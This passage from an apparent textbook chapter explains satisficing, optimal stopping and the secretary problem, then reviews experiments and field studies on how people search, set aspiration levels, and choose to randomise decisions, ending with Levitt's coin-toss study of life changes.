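Standards of 65 and 95 are both 15 away from the best one, 80, but the low standard leaves her about 3 worse off and the high one leaves her 22.5 worse off. The difference arises because each further point of quality takes much longer to find near the top of the range. Raising the standard from 65 to 80 improves the accepted offer by 7.5 and requires about two more looks, while raising it from 80 to 95 adds another 7.5 but requires fifteen more.

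Any standard between 57 and 90 nets more on average than deciding in advance to see a fixed number of offers and take the best. The best of *n* offers averages 100n/(n + 1), and seeing them costs 2n, so the most profitable number is six, which nets 85.7 − 12 = 73.7. A fixed number does worse because she pays for five more offers even when the first is a 97, and she stops after six even when all of them are poor.

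When a search has a deadline, lowering the standard over time is part of the best plan, because fewer chances remain after each refusal. Suppose the searcher will get five offers at no cost and must take the last if she has refused the others. The last offer is worth 50 on average, so she should accept the fourth if it is above 50. With two offers left, she can therefore expect 0.5 × 75 + 0.5 × 50 = 62.5, so she should accept the third if it is above 62.5. Working backwards gives standards of about 74, 70, 62.5 and 50 for the first four offers. Ana's rising rent limit makes sense for the same reason, even if she never does the calculation.

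### The secretary problem

In these calculations the searcher knows the range of offers before she starts, but in the *secretary problem*, a well-known puzzle in statistics, she doesn't. An employer interviews a known number of applicants in random order. She can tell how each compares with those before, but not how good the rest will be. She must hire or reject each one on the spot and can't go back. She succeeds only if she hires the best applicant.

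Her best plan is to reject the first 37% whatever they are like, remember the best of them, and then hire the first applicant who is better. To see where 37% comes from, let *x* be the fraction she automatically rejects, and suppose the best applicant arrives a fraction *t* of the way through. If *t* is less than *x*, the employer has already lost her. Otherwise the employer hires her only if the best of all the earlier applicants was in the rejected group, since someone later would have got the job first. The chance of that is x/t. Averaging over every position where the best applicant might be gives a chance of success of

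x × ln(1/x)

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is highest when *x* is 1/e, or about 0.37, and the chance of success is then also about 0.37.

Artinger and colleagues point out that the 37% rule is a form of satisficing. The employer rejects the early applicants but uses them to learn what aspiration level is realistic. She sets that level at the best of them and hires the first later applicant who exceeds it.

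But few people would count the second-best applicant as a total failure. In *From Pride and Prejudice to Persuasion*, the psychologists Todd and Miller simulated searches through 10,000 random lists of 100 candidates, with values from 1 to 100. They varied how many candidates the searcher let pass before setting a standard. A searcher who then found no one better had to take the last candidate.

| Goal | Best share to let pass | Result | Result with the 37% rule |
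|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average value | 9% | Nearly 92 | 81 |
| A candidate in the top tenth | 14% | 83% succeed | 67% succeed |
| Avoiding the bottom quarter | 3% | Under 1% fail | Over 9% fail |

The 37% rule does worse on these goals because 37% of the time the best candidate is among the first 37. Nobody later can beat her, so the searcher goes through everyone and ends up with the last candidate, who is only average. With a 9% sample this happens 9% of the time, though the chance of getting the best candidate falls to about 22%. A long sample also takes time, and searchers using the 37% rule saw 74 candidates on average before choosing.

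A searcher who doesn't know how many candidates there will be can't work out 9% or 37% of them. Todd and Miller found that a rule they call "Try a Dozen" works well for a wide range of candidate numbers. The searcher looks at twelve candidates and then takes the next one who is better than all twelve.

These rules assume that the chosen candidate always agrees. After his first wife died in 1611, the astronomer Johannes Kepler spent two years investigating eleven possible second wives. His friends recommended the fourth, but she turned him down because he had kept her waiting too long, and he married the fifth. When Todd and Miller allowed candidates to refuse, both the 37% rule and Try a Dozen did very badly for all but the most sought-after searchers. Searchers did better if they used early offers and rejections to judge how desirable they were and set their standard accordingly. An employer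 in a tight labour market, or a buyer bidding against others for a house, has the same reason to note which offers are accepted.

### Is satisficing just maximising with search costs?

Some economists reply to Simon that people maximise once search costs are counted, and they would say the same of the searcher with a standard of 80. If they are right, there is no need for a separate theory of satisficing.

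The calculation above supports part of this. When the searcher knows the distribution of offers, the best rule is to take the first offer that meets a standard. Artinger and colleagues describe this as a common finding in economics and statistics, and credit Simon with the first such model, in the appendix to his 1955 article.

But Simon included the model partly to show how much a seller would need to know to use it. Comparing each offer with a set price is easy, but finding the best price requires almost complete information about how likely every offer is in every future period. A seller who lacks that information and will accept a "more bumbling kind of rationality" sets his price quite high, watches what people offer, and adjusts the price gradually until someone meets it.

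Using the earlier numbers, suppose a seller wrongly believes that offers run from 0 to 120 when they stop at 100. She calculates correctly for the range she believes in, (120 − r)²/240 = 2, and gets a standard of about 98. If she sticks to it, she will see about 52 offers on average and lose about 6 after costs. If she instead lowers it by 5 each time she refuses an offer, she will net about 75, only 5 less than if she had known the true range.

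She has no good reason for choosing 5 instead of 4 or 6. The adjustment works because it limits the damage from setting the standard too high, which is the more harmful mistake. It can't correct a standard that is too low, because the first acceptable offer ends the search. This supports Simon's advice to start with a high standard, provided the searcher is willing to lower it reasonably fast.

A good maximiser would learn too. After ten refusals she would begin to doubt that offers reach 120, and would recalculate. But to calculate how far to revise her standard, she needs to specify beforehand which ranges are possible and how likely each one is. She has even less evidence for those figures than she had for the range itself, and the calculation is much harder.

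Selten took this point further, in an argument that Hegelich and colleagues restate. Someone with limited time and an unfamiliar problem must decide how to divide that time between ways of tackling it. Deciding this well is another problem that takes time, and so is deciding how long to spend on that decision. If every level takes at least some minimum amount of time, she can never optimise the whole process. At some point she has to use a method that she hasn't shown to be the best. One round of arithmetic may still be well worth doing, though, and the argument doesn't apply to familiar problems, for which she already has a method.

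We can also turn satisficing into maximising by definition, if we give every satisfactory outcome a value of 1 and every other outcome a value of 0. Anyone who takes a satisfactory option has then maximised. But this doesn't help us choose the standard. It also misdescribes the seller who takes the higher of two satisfactory offers made on the same day, since both offers would be worth 1 to him.

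*Satisficing: A 'Pretty Good' Heuristic* (Bendor, Kumar and Siegel, 2011) models people who choose repeatedly and have explicit aspiration levels, without assuming that they maximise, and compares their behaviour with the best possible. In one class of problems, satisficing can lead to the best behaviour in the long run. In the rest, it leads to sensible behaviour that falls short of the best.

Simon didn't think satisficing and optimizing were opposed. He accepted that people may adjust their aspiration levels rationally, and that it is often useful to ask whether one procedure is better than another. A dealer with records of a thousand past sales knows roughly what offers to expect and can use the records to calculate a good standard. A family selling its only house has no such records, and would do better to start with a high standard and lower it than to trust a precise answer based on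 a guess.

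## Whether people and firms satisfice, and how well it serves them

Even if Ana's colleagues knew every flat that came on the market during her two weeks, and which one she took, they couldn't tell how she chose. If she took the best flat, she may have compared them all, or the first one that met her standard may have happened to be the best. If she took a worse one, she may have stopped early, or she may like it more than they would. If she chose differently from the same list on two occasions, she may have looked at the flats in a different order. *Search and Satisficing* (Caplin, Dean and Martin, 2011) points out that final choices can count against satisficing only if we assume that the order of search never changes. Researchers therefore need a record of the search itself, such as what a person looked at, in what order, and what she would have taken if she had stopped sooner.

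### Prizes written as sums

Caplin and colleagues ran experiments with students at New York University. The students chose from lists of 10, 20 or 40 prizes, each a dollar amount written out in words as a chain of three (easy) or seven (hard) additions and subtractions. Most prizes were small, averaging about $4, and the students saw a graph of the distribution beforehand. In the first experiment, only the final choice counted and there was no time limit. The 22 students missed the best prize in 38% of rounds and gave up an average of $3.12 a round.

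In the main experiment, 76 students had two minutes in which they could change their selection as often as they liked. The computer then picked a random moment from those two minutes and paid them for whatever they had selected at that moment, so it made sense to always keep the best prize found so far selected. A satisficer would switch only to more valuable prizes, and would keep searching until her prize was above a certain level, then stop.

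When they switched, 68 of the 76 students moved to a better prize far more consistently than they would have by clicking at random. The researchers then estimated one stopping level for each type of list, allowing it to vary a little from decision to decision.

| Options | Missed the best, easy sums | Missed the best, hard sums | Stopping level, easy sums | Stopping level, hard sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
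| 10 | 11% | 47% | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | 26% | 59% | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | 38% | 81% | $15.54 | $10.84 |

These levels correctly sorted about 86% of decisions to stop or continue with easy sums and 78% with hard ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Two other explanations fit the choices less well. If students had searched for a fixed time, those who found a good prize early would have kept looking, but they stopped quickly. If students had examined every prize and added badly, their errors would have had to be enormous. Even with errors that large, a simulation missed the best prize in only 44% of the longest, hardest lists, while the students missed it in 81%.

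Stopping levels fell when the sums were harder, as they should when each look takes more effort. But they also rose with the length of the list, which the theory of optimal search doesn't predict. At the optimal stopping level, the value of another look equals its cost, and the number of prizes still unseen affects neither. With these prizes, another look is worth about 4e<sup>−r/4</sup> dollars to someone who holds *r* dollars. When only the final choice counted, students stopped at about $10 in easy lists of ten and $16 in easy lists of forty. For both levels to be optimal, a look would have to cost 32 cents in the short list and 7 cents in the long one, although the sums were equally hard.

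Caplin and colleagues suggest that the students brought a habit from outside the laboratory, where shoppers who don't know what is available can learn more by looking further when the selection is large. The students already knew the distribution. They also didn't lower their standards as a round went on, even though later discoveries were less likely to affect their pay. Incentives still had some effect. Students missed the best prize in 34% of rounds when only the final choice counted, 40% when the researchers added a time limit, and 44% when pay depended on a random moment (weighting the six types of list equally). This looks more like people roughly adjusting a rule of thumb than recalculating a standard for each task.

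About half the students in the main experiment searched from the top of the screen to the bottom, and they were more likely to miss the best prize when it was low on the list.

### Following people's eyes

*Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure* (Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues, 2011) used an eye tracker to see which options people considered. Forty-one hungry students rated 70 snacks, then chose from pictures of 4, 9 or 16 of them within three seconds. They could eat their choice from one randomly selected round, or lost $3 if they had not chosen in time.

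The students looked at 3.3 snacks on average in sets of four but only 5.5 in sets of sixteen. They picked the best snack they had seen in about 70–75% of rounds. The chance that they stopped looking rose gradually with the snack's rating and never passed 50%, even in the first two seconds. Under strict satisficing, it should jump from almost zero to certainty when a snack meets the standard. The chance of stopping also rose with the number of snacks seen. Reutskaja and colleagues conclude that people become more likely to stop as time passes and as the best snack so far improves, without a sharp threshold for either.

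A gradual rise could also appear if each student had a sharp standard but the standards differed. Such differences can't easily explain why students so often continued after seeing a snack with the highest rating. But students had little reason to satisfice in this task, since they lost nothing by looking until the three seconds were nearly up.

Stüttgen, Boatwright and Monroe found more support for satisficing in *A Satisficing Choice Model* (2012), which also used eye tracking. In their model, a shopper stops searching once she finds a satisfactory product. Every feature must be acceptable, so a low price can't make up for a bad flavour. On choices set aside for testing, the model predicted better than a standard model in which strengths offset weaknesses. This supports satisficing as a description of shopping, but the two models differ in several ways, so the stopping rule alone may not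 explain the better predictions.

### Looking one step ahead

People can also decide when to stop by asking whether the next piece of information is worth its cost. In Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues, in *Costly Information Acquisition*, the proposal is that they do this as if each search were their last. The first experiment gave 129 students games like this one:

| Project | Payoff if it succeeds | Chance of success |
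|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | 100% |
| 2 | $21 | 9% |
| 3 | $10 | 76% |

A student could pay $1 to learn whether project 2 or project 3 would succeed, and could then pay to investigate the other before taking one successful project. Someone looking one step ahead compares the gains over the certain $1. Investigating project 2 is worth 0.09 × $20 − $1 = $0.80 and investigating project 3 is worth 0.76 × $9 − $1 = $5.84, so she starts with project 3. But the best plan starts with project 2, because if it fails she can still turn to project 3.

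Across five games in which the two methods differed, 63% of first moves matched the one-step method and 34% matched the best plan. The one-step method earns only slightly less, however. In the game above, it earns $7.03 on average after costs, compared with $7.11 for the best plan.

A second experiment, with 388 students, was closer to shopping for a television. Each game offered eight goods with ten features, nine of them hidden until the student clicked on them. In one part, students had 25 minutes to play as many games as they liked. The one-step method predicted quite well how thoroughly they would search each game, with a correlation of 0.66. Three rules that stopped when a good reached a fixed total value had correlations close to zero. The students also tended to stop after uncovering many features, whatever they had found. They would have earned more by spending less time on each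 game.

This is strong evidence against one fixed standard for every game. It is weaker evidence against Simon's version, in which standards adjust and options arrive one at a time, because these students saw one feature of all eight goods at the start. Gabaix and colleagues did find a small sign of adjustment, as students searched slightly more after a game that had paid well.

*When and how to satisfice* (Hey, Permana and Rochanahastin, 2017) tested whether people know when satisficing is worthwhile. The 48 participants faced 100 problems, each with a hidden set of payoffs between 1 and 100. They could take the lowest payoff for free, pay a larger fee to get the highest, or pay a smaller fee to ask whether any payoff reached a level they named. After asking, they could stop and receive the lowest payoff known to meet their standard, or ask again.

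The researchers compared participants' choices with a theory by the economist Charles Manski, in which people limit how far they could fall short of the best result. In the theory, they ask about the midpoint of the remaining range, and each answer halves that range. If each question costs 1, up to six are worthwhile, since six halvings reduce a range of 99 to about 1.5 and a seventh would reduce it by less than 1.

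Participants set their levels fairly close to the midpoint but followed the theory less well on whether to search at all. Only 56% of their choices among the three methods matched the theory, and they took the free option in half the problems, although the theory recommended it in only 17.5%. They still earned more than the theory's average, 31.8 units against 24.3. A plan that protects against the worst shortfall may not earn the most on average, so departing from it wasn't necessarily a mistake.

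### Used-car dealers

Students in these experiments usually knew the range of prizes, and often their probabilities. Artinger and colleagues conclude from six decades of research that satisficing typically does worse than optimising under risk but can be highly effective under uncertainty. A used-car dealer faces more uncertainty than the students did, because he has few identical cars to compare and doesn't know who will walk in next week.

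In *How heuristic pricing shapes the aggregate market*, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2025) followed two BMW models on a German website for 15 months and interviewed 55 dealers. They describe a pricing rule with three settings: the first price, how long to keep it, and how much to change it if the car hasn't sold. The price serves as the dealer's aspiration level.

The average dealer started 46% of the way from the lowest to the highest price for matching cars. Only about 12% started at or near the bottom of that range. Dealers facing more competitors or more potential buyers can learn sooner that a price is too high. The researchers found that dealers adapted the rule's settings to local conditions.

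The rule explains why a dealer may offer two practically identical cars at different prices. If he cuts prices by €800 every four weeks, a car that arrived five weeks ago costs €800 less than a matching one that arrived yesterday. For 14% of the cars in the study, the same dealer offered a matching car at a different price on the same day.

Artinger and Gigerenzer classify 97% of 628 dealers as using an aspiration-level rule, but that figure must include most of the 117 dealers who never changed a price. A fixed price is an aspiration level, but it is no evidence that the dealer adjusts that level. The 511 dealers who changed prices, 81% of the total, are better evidence for the full rule. Price cuts alone would not show that a dealer follows it, since an optimising seller with a deadline would also cut his price.

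The researchers also report first evidence that the rule can earn more than the pricing strategy in the economic model that best fits the market as a whole. In that model, sellers choose prices at random within a range, because some buyers look for the cheapest car and others don't. Beating this strategy doesn't show that the dealers' prices were the best possible. The researchers also had to treat the last asking price recorded on the website as a sign of what buyers would pay.

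### Taxi drivers with a daily target

A taxi driver can satisfice by going home once she has earned enough. Suppose her target is $240 a day. On a day when she earns $30 an hour, she stops after 8 hours, and on a day when she earns $20 an hour, she works 12. Over the two days she makes $480 in 20 hours. Working 10 hours each day would earn her $500, and working 12 hours on the good day and 8 on the bad one would earn her $520.

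In 1997 Colin Camerer, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Richard Thaler reported that, in two of their three sets of records, New York cab drivers worked significantly fewer hours on days when hourly earnings were higher. The pattern was strongest among inexperienced drivers. The economists estimated that drivers could earn about 5% more by working the same hours every day and about 10% more by working longer on good days.

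Measuring this is difficult because hourly earnings are income divided by hours. If a driver records too many hours, the day looks both longer and worse paid, so recording errors can produce the same pattern. Camerer and his colleagues tried to correct for this by using other drivers' earnings on the same day. In 2005, Henry Farber instead examined the decision to stop after each trip. He found that it depended mainly on how long drivers had worked, with only a small effect of income, and that earnings in one hour did little to predict earnings in the next. If so, a driver who goes home after a lucky morning gives up little, because the afternoon is unlikely to be unusually good.

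Vincent Crawford and Juanjuan Meng reanalysed Farber's data in 2011 and argued that drivers have targets for both hours and income. On a good day they reach the income target first and continue towards the hours target, while on a bad day the reverse happens. The target they reach second has more influence on when they stop, which could explain why the effect of income is easy to miss.

Farber returned to the question in 2015 with records of all New York taxi trips from 2009 to 2013. Drivers generally worked longer when they could earn more. New drivers who responded less to earnings were more likely to leave the trade, and those who stayed learned to work more on good days. These findings make it unlikely that income targets cause large, lasting losses. But in 2021 Neil Thakral and Linh Tô found that drivers were still more likely to stop after earning more, especially if the money had come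 recently. Their explanation is that drivers have an income target that gradually adjusts to the day's earnings. By evening, a driver has come to expect the money from a morning windfall, so it affects the decision to stop less than a windfall from the past hour. Such a target would affect some decisions to stop, but it wouldn't make drivers quit early on every good day.

### Firms that search when results disappoint

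In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March applied Simon's ideas to companies. They argued that managers judge results against targets based on the firm's past performance and the performance of similar firms. When results fall below a target, managers look for a solution, starting close to the problem and to the firm's current practices. If sales drop, they are likely to examine the sales department before they reconsider the whole business. When results meet the targets, managers have less reason to search.

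A profit-maximising firm would also reconsider its methods after bad results. Cyert and March's theory differs by predicting that a firm's response to its performance changes around its target. In a 1998 study of American radio stations, Henrich Greve found that stations became less likely to switch formats as their audience share improved, and that the likelihood fell faster above the target than below it. In a 2003 study of Japanese shipbuilders, he found that firms spent more on research and development when they performed poorly.

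Firms performing below target don't always take more risks. Audia and Greve reported in 2006 that small shipbuilders in this position were less willing to expand their production facilities, while large ones either took more risk or showed no change. A large firm can survive a failed expansion that would bankrupt a small one.

These studies have to infer the target, usually from the firm's earlier results and those of its competitors. Philip Bromiley and Jared Harris showed in 2014 that the method of calculating the target affects the findings. In a 2018 review, Hart Posen and colleagues criticized researchers for concentrating on what firms did after poor results and paying too little attention to how they searched.

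It is harder still to tell whether searching only after disappointments serves firms well. Part of a bad year is often bad luck, so results tend to improve the next year even if managers do nothing. A test would have to compare firms that searched with similar firms that had equally bad results but didn't search. The rule helps managers because they can't examine everything at once, but a firm with easy targets may miss a much better method while its results remain acceptable.

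### Maximisers and satisficers as personality types

In 2002, the psychologist Barry Schwartz and his colleagues studied whether some people generally try to get the best while others settle for good enough. In a 13-item questionnaire, they asked people, for example, whether they keep checking other radio stations when they like what is playing, and whether they find it hard to choose a film to rent. Across seven samples totalling more than 1,700 people, those with higher scores, whom Schwartz called *maximisers*, tended to be less happy and less satisfied with life, and to report more regret and depression.

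Sheena Iyengar, Rachael Wells and Schwartz then followed 548 students from 11 universities who were looking for their first jobs after graduation. They reported in 2006 that maximisers started on salaries about 20% higher than satisficers, roughly $44,500 against $37,100. But the maximisers were less satisfied with the jobs they accepted and felt worse during the search.

A higher salary doesn't show that the longer search was worthwhile. In the earlier example with offers from 0 to 100, raising the standard from 80 to 95 brought better offers but a lower net result. The researchers also didn't assign students to maximise, so more ambitious students might earn more and be harder to please however they searched.

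Later studies reproduced parts of the pattern. Andrew Parker, Wändi Bruine de Bruin and Baruch Fischhoff found in 2007 that people who scored higher on Schwartz's scale reported more regret and worse outcomes from real-life decisions. Arne Roets, Schwartz and Yanjun Guan found in 2012 that maximisers were less content in the United States and western Europe, but not in China.

Critics asked whether the questionnaire measures maximising. Finding it hard to choose a film shows difficulty with deciding, which someone who wants the best film may not have. In 2008, Dalia Diab, Michael Gillespie and Scott Highhouse wrote a new scale focused on wanting the best, and people who scored highly on it were no less satisfied with life. In 2011, Hye Bin Rim and colleagues found that unhappiness was associated with difficulty deciding and constant searching for alternatives, while high standards tended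 to be associated with well-being.

Nathan Cheek and Schwartz accepted much of this criticism in 2016. After reviewing the competing scales, they proposed separating the goal of getting the best from the strategy of searching many alternatives. Simon's satisficers could also have high standards. The unhappiness Schwartz first reported is therefore better evidence about people who struggle to decide and keep searching than about everyone who wants the best.

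### Do more options make people worse off?

Schwartz blamed some of the maximisers' unhappiness on having too many options. The best-known evidence, which Iyengar and Mark Lepper described in 2000, comes from a tasting stand in a Californian grocery shop. When the stand displayed 24 jams, 60% of passing customers stopped, but only 3% of those who stopped went on to buy a jar. With six jams, 40% stopped and 30% of them bought one. Psychologists call this effect *choice overload*.

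Choice overload hasn't proved general. In 2010 Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined 50 published and unpublished experiments, including attempts to repeat the jam study, and found an average effect of almost zero. The results varied widely, with more options helping in some experiments and hurting in others. In 2015 Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman examined why, and found that overload was more likely when the options were hard to compare, the task was difficult, people weren't sure what they liked, or they were trying to choose with as little effort as possible.

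When prizes are written as sums, making the sums harder can cancel the benefit of having more options. The best prize should average about $12 in a list of ten and $17 in a list of forty. Subtracting what students in the first experiment lost by missing the best prize leaves estimated earnings of about $11 from ten easy sums and $15 from forty, but about $10 from either list when the sums were hard.

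## Flipping a coin over a personal decision

Someone who can't decide between two options can flip a coin and follow the result. She has an even chance of getting the better or the worse option, so on average she loses half the difference in their expected values. In the launch example, launching has an expected value of €20,000 and staying out is worth nothing. If Marta flips a coin, she can expect €10,000, which is €10,000 less than if she launched.

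The cost also depends on which options she includes in the draw. Suppose she also has the €40,000 offer for her design, and she rolls a die to choose between selling, launching and doing nothing. She can expect €20,000, half of what selling would bring. She would do better to rule out the clearly worse options first.

A flipped coin is slightly more likely to land on the side that faced up at the start. *Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started* (2023) reports that this happened in 50.8% of 350,757 flips. If Marta's coin always started with "launch" facing up, the bias would be worth €160 to her. She can remove it by choosing the starting side at random.

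### Why a close call isn't enough

People usually think of flipping a coin when two options seem about equal. Options can seem equal because they are alike, as two brands of salt are, or because either might turn out much better and the chooser can't tell which. In the second case, flipping a coin may be little worse than choosing now, but much worse than finding out more first.

Marta's launch is a choice of this kind. The coin would cost her €10,000, while the market survey is worth €32,000 before its price. The survey is worth even more when the options are closer. If the grinder's chance of success were exactly one in three, launching and staying out would both have an expected value of zero, and flipping a coin between them would cost nothing. But if she ordered the survey and launched only after a favourable result, she could expect

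1/3 × 0.8 × €200,000 − 2/3 × 0.2 × €100,000 = €40,000

The survey is worth most when her chance of success makes the two options tie, because she then has no reason to prefer either and any real evidence can change what she does.

The same reasoning applies to Ana's choice of flat, on a smaller scale. She valued the flat by the park at €60 a month and the one above the bakery at €80, so flipping a coin would cost her €10 a month on average. Suppose she could learn whether the ovens are noisy by standing outside the bakery at four in the morning. She would take the bakery flat if it was quiet and the park flat if it wasn't, for an expected value of 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 60 = €158 a month. The information would therefore be worth €78 a month to her, the difference between €158 and the €80 she expects from the bakery flat without it.

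A coin makes more sense when the options are close and the chooser can't cheaply learn anything that would separate them. Even then, she could just as well take whichever comes first in the alphabet. If she has no idea which option is better, every way of picking has the same expected value. The coin needs some other advantage, such as ending a week of dithering. (Institutions draw lots to be fair and players randomise to keep opponents guessing, but Ana has neither applicants nor opponents.)

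### Expected utility and regret

A person who maximises expected utility may be willing to flip a coin, but she never strictly prefers it to both options. Ana gave the park flat a utility of 8 and the bakery flat 7. Flipping a coin between them has an expected utility of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 7 = 7.5, and an average of two numbers can't be higher than the larger one. Being cautious doesn't change this, because her utilities already reflect how she feels about risk. Agranov and Ortoleva therefore treat a strict preference for randomising as evidence that a person's preferences are incomplete or don't follow expected utility (*Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, 2022).

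Marta can prefer the coin under other rules. One rule, which goes back to a 1951 article by Leonard Savage, is to minimize the largest possible regret. Regret is the difference between what a person gets and the most she could have got, given how things turned out. If Marta launches and the grinder fails, her regret is €100,000. If she stays out and it would have succeeded, her regret is €200,000.

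| Marta's method | Regret if the grinder would succeed | Regret if it would fail | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | €0 | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| Don't launch | €200,000 | €0 | €200,000 |
| Flip a fair coin | €100,000 on average | €50,000 on average | €100,000 |
| Roll a die and launch on 1 to 4 | €66,667 on average | €66,667 on average | €66,667 |

A fair coin does no better than launching, but the die does better than either option alone. The rule ignores probabilities, though. If success has a 40% chance, as Marta thinks, rolling the die has an expected value of about €13,300, or €6,700 less than launching.

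The lower regret is also only an average over the faces of the die. If Marta rolls a five and stays out, she may still miss a gain of €200,000, just as if she had decided to stay out herself. Rolling the die reduces her regret only if she judges the method before she rolls, or if she blames the die afterwards.

Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2014), in *Flipping a Coin*, built a theory on that second possibility. They describe a *responsibility-averse* person, who mostly behaves like an expected-utility maximiser but dislikes having made a choice that turns out to be wrong. She feels responsible if she picks an option herself and the other proves better. Flipping a coin gives her a chance of getting the better option, whichever it is, and lets her blame the coin if she doesn't get it. She may accept a somewhat worse result on average to avoid feeling responsible.

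### Do people want to randomise?

Dwenger and her colleagues looked for this preference among applicants to German universities. In some subjects, a central office allocated places under several quotas, and applicants had to submit a separate ranking of universities for each without knowing which ranking would matter. Someone who put Berlin above Munich on one list and Munich above Berlin on another was in effect leaving the choice to the procedure. After excluding applicants who could have had a strategic reason to do this, the researchers found that 14% submitted contradictory rankings. They estimate that at least a fifth of these, or about 3% of applicants, went to a university they liked less than one they would have got with consistent lists.

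Some applicants may have misunderstood the complicated allocation rules, so the researchers ran simpler experiments with shop vouchers. In one, students chose between two vouchers twice, knowing that a random draw would decide which choice counted, and 28% chose differently the second time. In another, students could ask for a lottery between the vouchers, and did so in 53% of cases. The researchers had deliberately picked vouchers of similar value, so students had very little to lose from the lottery. The journal version, *Flipping a coin* (2018), adds a survey of university applicants that supports the view that applicants randomised on purpose.

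In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2015), Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva had 80 students in Los Angeles choose between pairs of gambles that depended on the roll of a four-sided die. For a fee of one token, worth five cents, students could have the computer flip a coin between the gambles. Twenty-nine percent of them did so at least once, mostly when neither gamble was clearly better. In one pair, the first gamble paid 38 tokens on three sides and 77 on the fourth, and the second paid 16 on two sides and 94 on the other two. The second gamble pays 7.25 tokens more on average, so flipping the coin instead of choosing the second gamble costs half of that plus the fee, or about 23 cents on average.

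The students also answered some questions three times in a row, knowing that the questions would repeat. Only one randomly chosen round from the main parts of the experiment would count. Seventy-one percent gave different answers to the same question at least once. They typically spent seven seconds on their first answer to a hard question and two seconds on each repeat, which suggests that they weren't thinking it through again. When the researchers put one question to 26 other students with stakes ten times as high, half varied their answers.

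Closeness in expected value explained little of this. One pair offered 17 tokens for certain or an even chance of 17 or 18. The options differ by only half a token on average, but nobody has a reason to take the first, and only 6% of students varied their answers when asked the question at intervals. For another pair, whose options differ by 7.25 tokens on average, 39% did. In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) replicated the basic result and found that task difficulty didn't explain the variation. People varied their answers when striking features of the gambles conflicted, such as the chances of the most extreme outcomes.

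#### Regret, responsibility or unsure preferences

Agranov and Ortoleva asked their students why they had varied their answers. Two readers classified the replies and agreed on 52 from students who had varied their answers in the repeated questions. Of these students, 41 said they had done so deliberately. About 70% of those who gave deliberate reasons mentioned hedging, variety or the riskiness of the gambles, and only about one in ten mentioned wanting to hand over the decision. Avoiding responsibility therefore doesn't seem to have been the main motive, though the students had little to feel responsible for because only a few dollars were at stake.

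Hedging is an odd reason here because these students were paid for only one round, so a gain in one round could not make up for a loss in another, as it can for someone who holds two shares. Some students may have carried over a habit that works elsewhere.

Others may have been unsure what they wanted. Someone who can't tell whether she cares more about a safe payment or a large prize may mix the two so that she doesn't commit entirely to the wrong one. In their 2022 survey, Agranov and Ortoleva describe an experiment in which people chose between a sure amount and an even chance of $20 or nothing. On average, people wanted to randomise for every sure amount between $5.30 and $12. A person with settled tastes who maximised expected utility would switch from the gamble to the sure payment at a single amount.

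The survey also mentions findings that no single explanation fits neatly. About a third of participants randomised between keeping €7.50 and giving themselves and another person €5 each, but only 6% did when choosing between money and a mug for themselves. That suggests guilt or fairness mattered in the first case. According to early results from another study, people who like to randomise over gains dislike doing so over losses. If avoiding blame were the main reason for randomising, we might expect the opposite, since losses give people more to blame themselves for.

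### Levitt's coin-toss experiment

People in these experiments chose between vouchers or small gambles, whereas the economist Steven Levitt persuaded people to toss coins over their jobs and relationships. For about a year from January 2013, visitors to his website who were struggling with a decision could pick it from a list or write their own, and the site would toss a simulated coin. Heads usually meant making a change, and tails meant leaving things as they were for at least two months. Visitors could ask for the best of three tosses, which has the same odds, and 56% did. Levitt analysed 22,511 tosses in *Heads or Tails* (2016) and surveyed people two and six months later. He also surveyed a friend or relative named by about 30% of them.

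At two months, people who got heads were 24.9 percentage points more likely to report having made the change than people who got tails. The difference was 11.1 points for decisions that outside raters considered important, such as quitting a job, ending a relationship or having a child. It was 36.4 points for less important ones, such as going on a diet or getting a tattoo. People were also more likely to follow the coin when it landed on tails, which meant making no change. The journal version, Levitt (2020), reports that 75% of those who got tails had stayed as they were at two months, while half of those who got heads had made the change.

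#### From the coin to happiness

People who made a change were happier afterwards. But someone with a good offer from another employer is more likely to quit, and might have been happier anyway, so comparing people who quit with people who stayed doesn't isolate the effect of quitting.

Levitt avoided this by comparing people by how their coin landed, regardless of what they then did. The heads and tails groups should have been alike on average before the toss. If the heads group is happier later, and the coin affects happiness only by changing what people do, then the extra changes made by the heads group must account for the whole difference. Statisticians call a random influence of this kind an *instrumental variable*.

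For important decisions at six months, Levitt's estimates imply that the heads group was 0.241 points happier on a scale from 1 to 10. The share who had made the change was 11.2 percentage points higher. If those extra changes produced the whole difference, each raised happiness by

0.241 ÷ 0.112 = 2.15 points

This is an average for people whose choice depended on the coin, not for those who would have quit or stayed whatever it showed.

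| Decisions | Effect of heads on making a change, two months | Same, six months | Effect of a change on happiness, two months | Same, six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24.9 points | 21.1 points | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Important | 11.1 points | 11.2 points | 0.55 | 2.15 |
| Less important | 36.4 points | 29.5 points | −0.07 | −0.08 |

Only the six-month happiness estimates for all decisions combined and for important ones are clearly different from zero. The 2.15 estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from about 0.9 to 3.4. At two months, people who changed because of the coin were more likely to say they had made the right decision, but their happiness had not clearly risen.

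#### Who took part and who answered

The people who used the site were mostly young, male and well educated, and many were fans of Levitt's work. They were also stuck on a decision and willing to toss a coin over it. The comparison between heads and tails is still fair, because they chose to take part before the toss, but their makeup limits who the results apply to. People who seek out such a site may be unusually slow to make changes they need. Levitt replies that such people should have gained a lot within two months but didn't. That reply is weak, because the benefits of a new job or the end of a relationship may take longer than two months to appear for anyone.

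Many people didn't answer the later surveys, and the six-month happiness figure for important decisions rests on 2,874 responses. Levitt used the friends' reports to check who hadn't answered. People who had followed the coin were 5 percentage points more likely to answer at two months and 7 points more likely at six. He estimates that this difference could account for about a fifth of the coin's apparent effect on important decisions at two months and 25–30% at six.

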